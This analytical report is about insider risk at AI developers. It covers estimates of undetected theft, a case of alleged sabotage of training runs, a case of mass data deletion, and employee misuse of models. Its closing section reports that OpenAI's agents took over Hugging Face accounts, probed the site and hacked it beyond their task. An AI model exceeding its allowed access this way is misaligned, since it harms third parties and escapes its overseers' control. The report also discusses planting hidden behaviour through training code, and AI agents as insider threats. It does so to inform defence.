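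A company with full records of its own incidents could estimate its total number of thefts, including undetected ones, with a method biologists use to count fish. In a hypothetical case, monitoring finds six thefts, outside tips reveal four, and two thefts are on both lists. Monitoring found half of the thefts revealed by tips, so its six may be about half of a total of 12. The method assumes that the two ways of finding thefts are independent. In practice, a thief whom monitoring catches early has less time to attract a tip, so fewer thefts will be on both lists and the estimate will tend to be too high.

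### Why short lags can mislead

Detection took 17 days in Li's case and two in Alfozan's, compared with 19 months in Ding's earlier case. Companies may have become faster, but recent cases that take a long time to discover would not be known yet. A list drawn up in early December 2026 can include a recorder planted on 28 September only if someone found it within about ten weeks. If another employee began copying files that same day and the company takes 19 months to notice, the case will not appear until the spring of 2028.

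The effect can be large even if companies eventually discover every theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one theft occurs each month for four years, and that companies find half of the thefts after one month and the other half after three years. By the end of the four years, they will have found nearly all of the 24 quick cases, but only the six slow ones from the first year. About 80% of the known thefts will have been found after one month, although the true share is 50%, and 18 thefts will still be undiscovered.

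The average lag before discovery leaves out thefts that companies never discover, so those thefts cannot lengthen it. The people who get caught are also not typical. Ding described Google's technology at a public event, Alfozan allegedly left his ID in a bag with a second recorder, and Li allegedly uploaded files from a monitored laptop. Someone who photographed a screen at home and told nobody would be much harder to catch, and the time it took to catch careless people is not a good guide to how long that would take.

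Some people at AI companies seem to have underestimated this problem. In The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a security official at the same laboratory. The official reportedly said the laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. Harris's colleagues were puzzled that anyone would expect a state-backed thief to reveal what it had stolen. The story is second-hand and more than two years old, but the mistake it describes is easy to make. A thief could use stolen methods to save money on a model that looked nothing like the original, or keep a copied model for a government's private use.

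### From known cases to a total

The simplest way to estimate the true number of thefts is to divide the number of known thefts by the share that companies detect. For illustration, if five thefts are known and companies detect half, there have been about ten, but if they detect a tenth, there have been about 50. No AI company appears to have published a measured detection rate, so any estimate has to assume one, and that assumption affects the result more than anything in the known cases.

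Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if everyone agreed that each theft has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, five detected thefts would be consistent with a total anywhere from fewer than 20 to more than 100.

Outsiders can also count a theft only if it becomes public, and companies do not always announce what they find. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed this only in October, after posts about him spread on Chinese social media. If companies detect half of all thefts and one in five of those becomes public, outsiders hear of only a tenth. Five public cases would then imply 50 thefts, of which the companies detected 25, so the public count would understate how well their monitoring works.

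A single detection rate also hides differences between kinds of theft. Suppose companies notice 80% of thefts of one kind, such as large uploads from a work laptop, and 5% of thefts of another kind. If four of the five known thefts are of the first kind and one is of the second, the estimate is five thefts of the first kind and 20 of the second, or 25 in all. If the one theft of the second kind had gone unnoticed, the estimate would have been five.

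A list of two known thefts could result from two thefts that companies always notice, or from about 20 that they notice a tenth of the time, so the number of known cases is not enough to estimate how many thefts occurred. RAND recommends tests in which a team acts as a disloyal employee, and these could supply the detection rate. If 20 trusted employees tried to take marked dummy files by different routes and the security team caught 12, the rate for those routes would be roughly 60%. Such a test would work only if the people who review the logs did not know about it.

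### What the absence of stolen weights shows

No employee of a leading developer is publicly known to have stolen the weights of one of its frontier models. This lack of known cases is evidence that such thefts are uncommon, and statisticians have a standard method for calculating how strong that evidence is.

Let r be the chance that one person with access steals the weights in a given year. By the same arithmetic as for the LLaMA recipients, the chance of no thefts in n person-years is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is about 3/n, the largest value that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. With an illustrative 20,000 person-years of access, the bound is 3/20,000, or 0.00015 a year for each person. For 2,000 people with access, that is at most 0.3 thefts a year, or about one every three years.

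This bound assumes that companies would notice every theft and that the public would hear about it. If companies would notice only half of thefts, the bound doubles.

| Share of thefts that would come to light | Upper bound on thefts a year among 2,000 people | Chance of at least one in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 | 26% |
| Half | 0.6 | 45% |
| A tenth | 3 | 95% |

These are the highest rates that fit the record at this level of confidence. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But a company could not show that theft of its weights was very unlikely by pointing out that it had never happened.

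Developers do not generally publish how many people can reach their weights, but the bound on thefts per year does not depend on that number if it has stayed constant. If 2,000 people have had access throughout, 20,000 person-years take ten years to accumulate, and the bound of 0.3 thefts a year is three divided by ten. The bound depends on the number of years without a theft, and AI companies have had weights that many outsiders badly wanted for only about four years. If there were no thefts in that time, the bound is 0.75 a year across the whole industry, even assuming every theft would come to light. If twice as many people have access now as the average over those years, the bound rises to 1.5.

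Past cases may also be a poor guide because models are now more valuable to steal. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that the real danger to the United States is the theft of models that companies use internally and have not released. A spy has more reason to bribe an engineer for the weights of a model that can find flaws in important software than for those of a 2023 chatbot.

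Security has also improved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, which may be too high given the insiders that Anthropic leaves out. If better security partly explains the clean record, that record is weaker evidence that employees are honest.

The count of zero also depends on whom it covers. Including the LLaMA and Mistral leaks would raise the 3 in the formula to about 6.3, but the person-years would then have to include everyone with approved access, so the bound for each person could rise or fall.

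### Damage to training at ByteDance

Tian's alleged sabotage at ByteDance is closer to the misuse of a model than any theft is. He had been an intern there since 2021 and worked on image-generating models in a team that served the company's advertising business. In November 2024 the company told its staff that he had attacked the team's training runs that June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The text of the notice is in 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026).

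Tian said in an October 2026 podcast that another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and the managers had done nothing, so he used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze that intern's work. He estimated that he did this about five times in ten days, and said he stopped each program by hand. He denied wanting computing power for himself, although he told Bloomberg that he had meant to free some for other researchers, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

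Less than 13 hours after the podcast, former colleagues published a reply of more than 10,000 Chinese characters. They wrote that the interference lasted from March to July 2024 and affected a whole training cluster. They accused Tian of changing the source code of PyTorch (the software that ran the training), adding noise to the weights of one component, and replacing the random numbers the runs relied on. The changes made the failures look like accidents, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article critical of Tian that counts five named signatories to the reply.

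According to the colleagues, the first target was a small research project run by interns, which used no more than 100 chips. After ByteDance put more money into video generation that April, the interference shifted to a larger project called Goku. Training failed often from May to July. The team kept checking logs and repeating runs on different machines, but could not tell whether the hardware, the data or the code was at fault. The colleagues say that Tian joined their meetings to find the cause.

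On 30 July a team member investigating a fault noticed by chance that code on one machine had been altered. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day colleagues found what looked like sabotage programs in Tian's personal directory. As at Google, the evidence was already in the logs, and an investigator who knew where to look could find a suspect quickly. Tian says in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) that ByteDance quickly removed his access once it had identified him.

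The extent of the damage is still disputed. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance said that early rumours, which mentioned 8,000 chips and losses of more than $10 million, were greatly exaggerated and that its official projects were unaffected. ByteDance has reason to play down an embarrassing failure, and the colleagues who lost months of work have reason to be angry. Two of the three witnesses whom 凤凰网 checked are listed as joint first authors on the Goku paper, which supports their claim to have been there but does not prove what Tian did to the code.

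ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The court awarded it 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. Tian accepts the award, but ByteDance has appealed. The company had at first left the matter to his university, and an insider said it sued because he kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern. If he had kept quiet, the public might have learned much less.

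Tian would have counted as a low risk under the trusted-insider argument. He had worked at ByteDance for three years, and he won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, weeks after the company sued him. A background check probably would not have predicted a quarrel between interns over computing time.

If the colleagues are right, the case also suggests that subtler sabotage could be harder to detect. The team started investigating because its training runs kept failing. Someone able to change training code unnoticed might instead try to give a model a hidden behaviour while the runs appeared normal. That would take more skill, but colleagues would have less reason to inspect the code. Nobody has accused Tian of attempting this.

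### Seventeen hours in Beijing

Wang's case is better established, because a court convicted him and a higher court rejected his appeal in June 2026. He worked on AI-made short dramas for a company that IT之家 did not name. The company had moved his department's files to a new computing cluster and told its staff they could no longer use the old one. Everyone, including Wang, confirmed receiving the message.

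At about 4 p.m. on 3 September 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster with an account and password he had used before. He looked for his own department's folder but could not find it, so he opened the folder of the department that made AI games, entered a command to delete its contents, and went home. Operations staff noticed something wrong, traced it to his computer and stopped the command after more than 17 hours. By then it had affected about 89 terabytes of data, including the department's models for making 3D objects from text and the data used to train them. All of the department's development projects stopped.

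The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. Ding received one day less than a year. The two countries' laws differ, but the harm was also different. Google kept using its chip designs while Ding had copies, whereas the games department could not work without its files. A lag of 17 hours was therefore far too long in Beijing, though it would have been an excellent result at Google.

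The company had withdrawn permission without making sure Wang's login stopped working. It had relied on a promise from people who no longer needed access. That mistake is easier to correct than trusting an engineer who does need access.

### Whether theft is evidence about misuse

Neither Tian nor Wang is accused of using a model to do something forbidden, such as planning a cyberattack. There are very few public examples of staff at leading developers doing this. The contractors who used Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work come closest, and they are not known to have caused serious harm. Anyone estimating the risk of internal misuse therefore has to decide how much to infer from cases of theft.

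There is a good case for inferring a lot about internal misuse of models from known thefts. The people who could steal a model are often the same people who could misuse it. Even when they aren't, the same recruiters hire them, they sign the same contracts, and the same security team reads their logs. Ding lied to an investigator and had an intern scan his badge, and someone willing to do that to hide a theft of files might also do it to hide misuse of a model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", which covers both theft and misuse.

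But selling documents and misusing a model appeal to different people. A thief normally needs a buyer, a new employer or a business plan. Someone might misuse a model out of curiosity, to win an argument with a colleague, to trade shares on what it finds, or because they are sure their cause is good. Tian described his conduct as a kind of rough justice.

Misuse is also easier to begin than theft. A thief has to get something out of the company, past any limits on transfers, while a person who misuses a model can do it with a tool their job requires. Far more employees can send a model questions than can copy its weights. If 2,000 people can use an unreleased model and only 50 of them can reach its weights, even a perfect record among the 50 would not be direct evidence about the other 1,950.

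Stealing files and misusing a model also leave different traces. A large upload to a private account is suspicious whatever the files contain, but a request to find a weakness in a piece of software may be a security engineer's ordinary work. To judge it, a reviewer has to understand the request and know what the person was supposed to be doing. Misuse is easier to record, because the company can log everything people ask its models but not what a thief does with files at home. The logs help only if they cover everyone and somebody reads them.

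Stolen weights can do more lasting harm than most misuse of models by employees, because that misuse ends when the company closes the account. But misuse may do damage sooner, and an employee may have access to a stronger model, with fewer restrictions and more computing power, than any thief could run alone.

The public record of employees misusing models is probably less complete than the record of theft, because the victims are different. When an engineer takes files to a competitor, the employer is the victim and has a reason to investigate and perhaps sue. People outside the company who are harmed by an employee's use of a model may never learn where the harm came from, and the company may prefer that they don't. If a senior executive misused a model for the company's benefit, no one inside might have both the evidence and a reason to complain.

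On balance, the theft cases are better evidence about companies than about people. Google's failure to read its own logs is a reason to doubt that it would have noticed misuse in those years, whatever the motive. But Ding's decision to sell his knowledge in China is little evidence of whether other engineers would misuse a model, and the honesty of thousands of engineers who stole nothing is only modest reassurance that they wouldn't.

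### Harm with no disloyal employee

The best-documented harm from a developer's internal use of its models came from a test that staff set up as part of their jobs, not from a disloyal employee. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the July hack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported. That delay was longer than the one xAI describes in Li's case, even though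 the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems and no employee was helping to conceal their activity.

Neither better vetting nor the threat of prison could have prevented this. The trusted-insider argument rests on the assumption that internal use is dangerous only if the people are, so it omits cases in which honest employees give a capable model a task and the model does something they never intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes treating the models themselves as insiders, since they also have authorised access and can do harm with it. Access limits and monitoring can apply to an AI agent much as they do to an engineer, but hiring checks and punishment have no obvious equivalent, so a company using AI agents has to rely on two of the four layers of trust.
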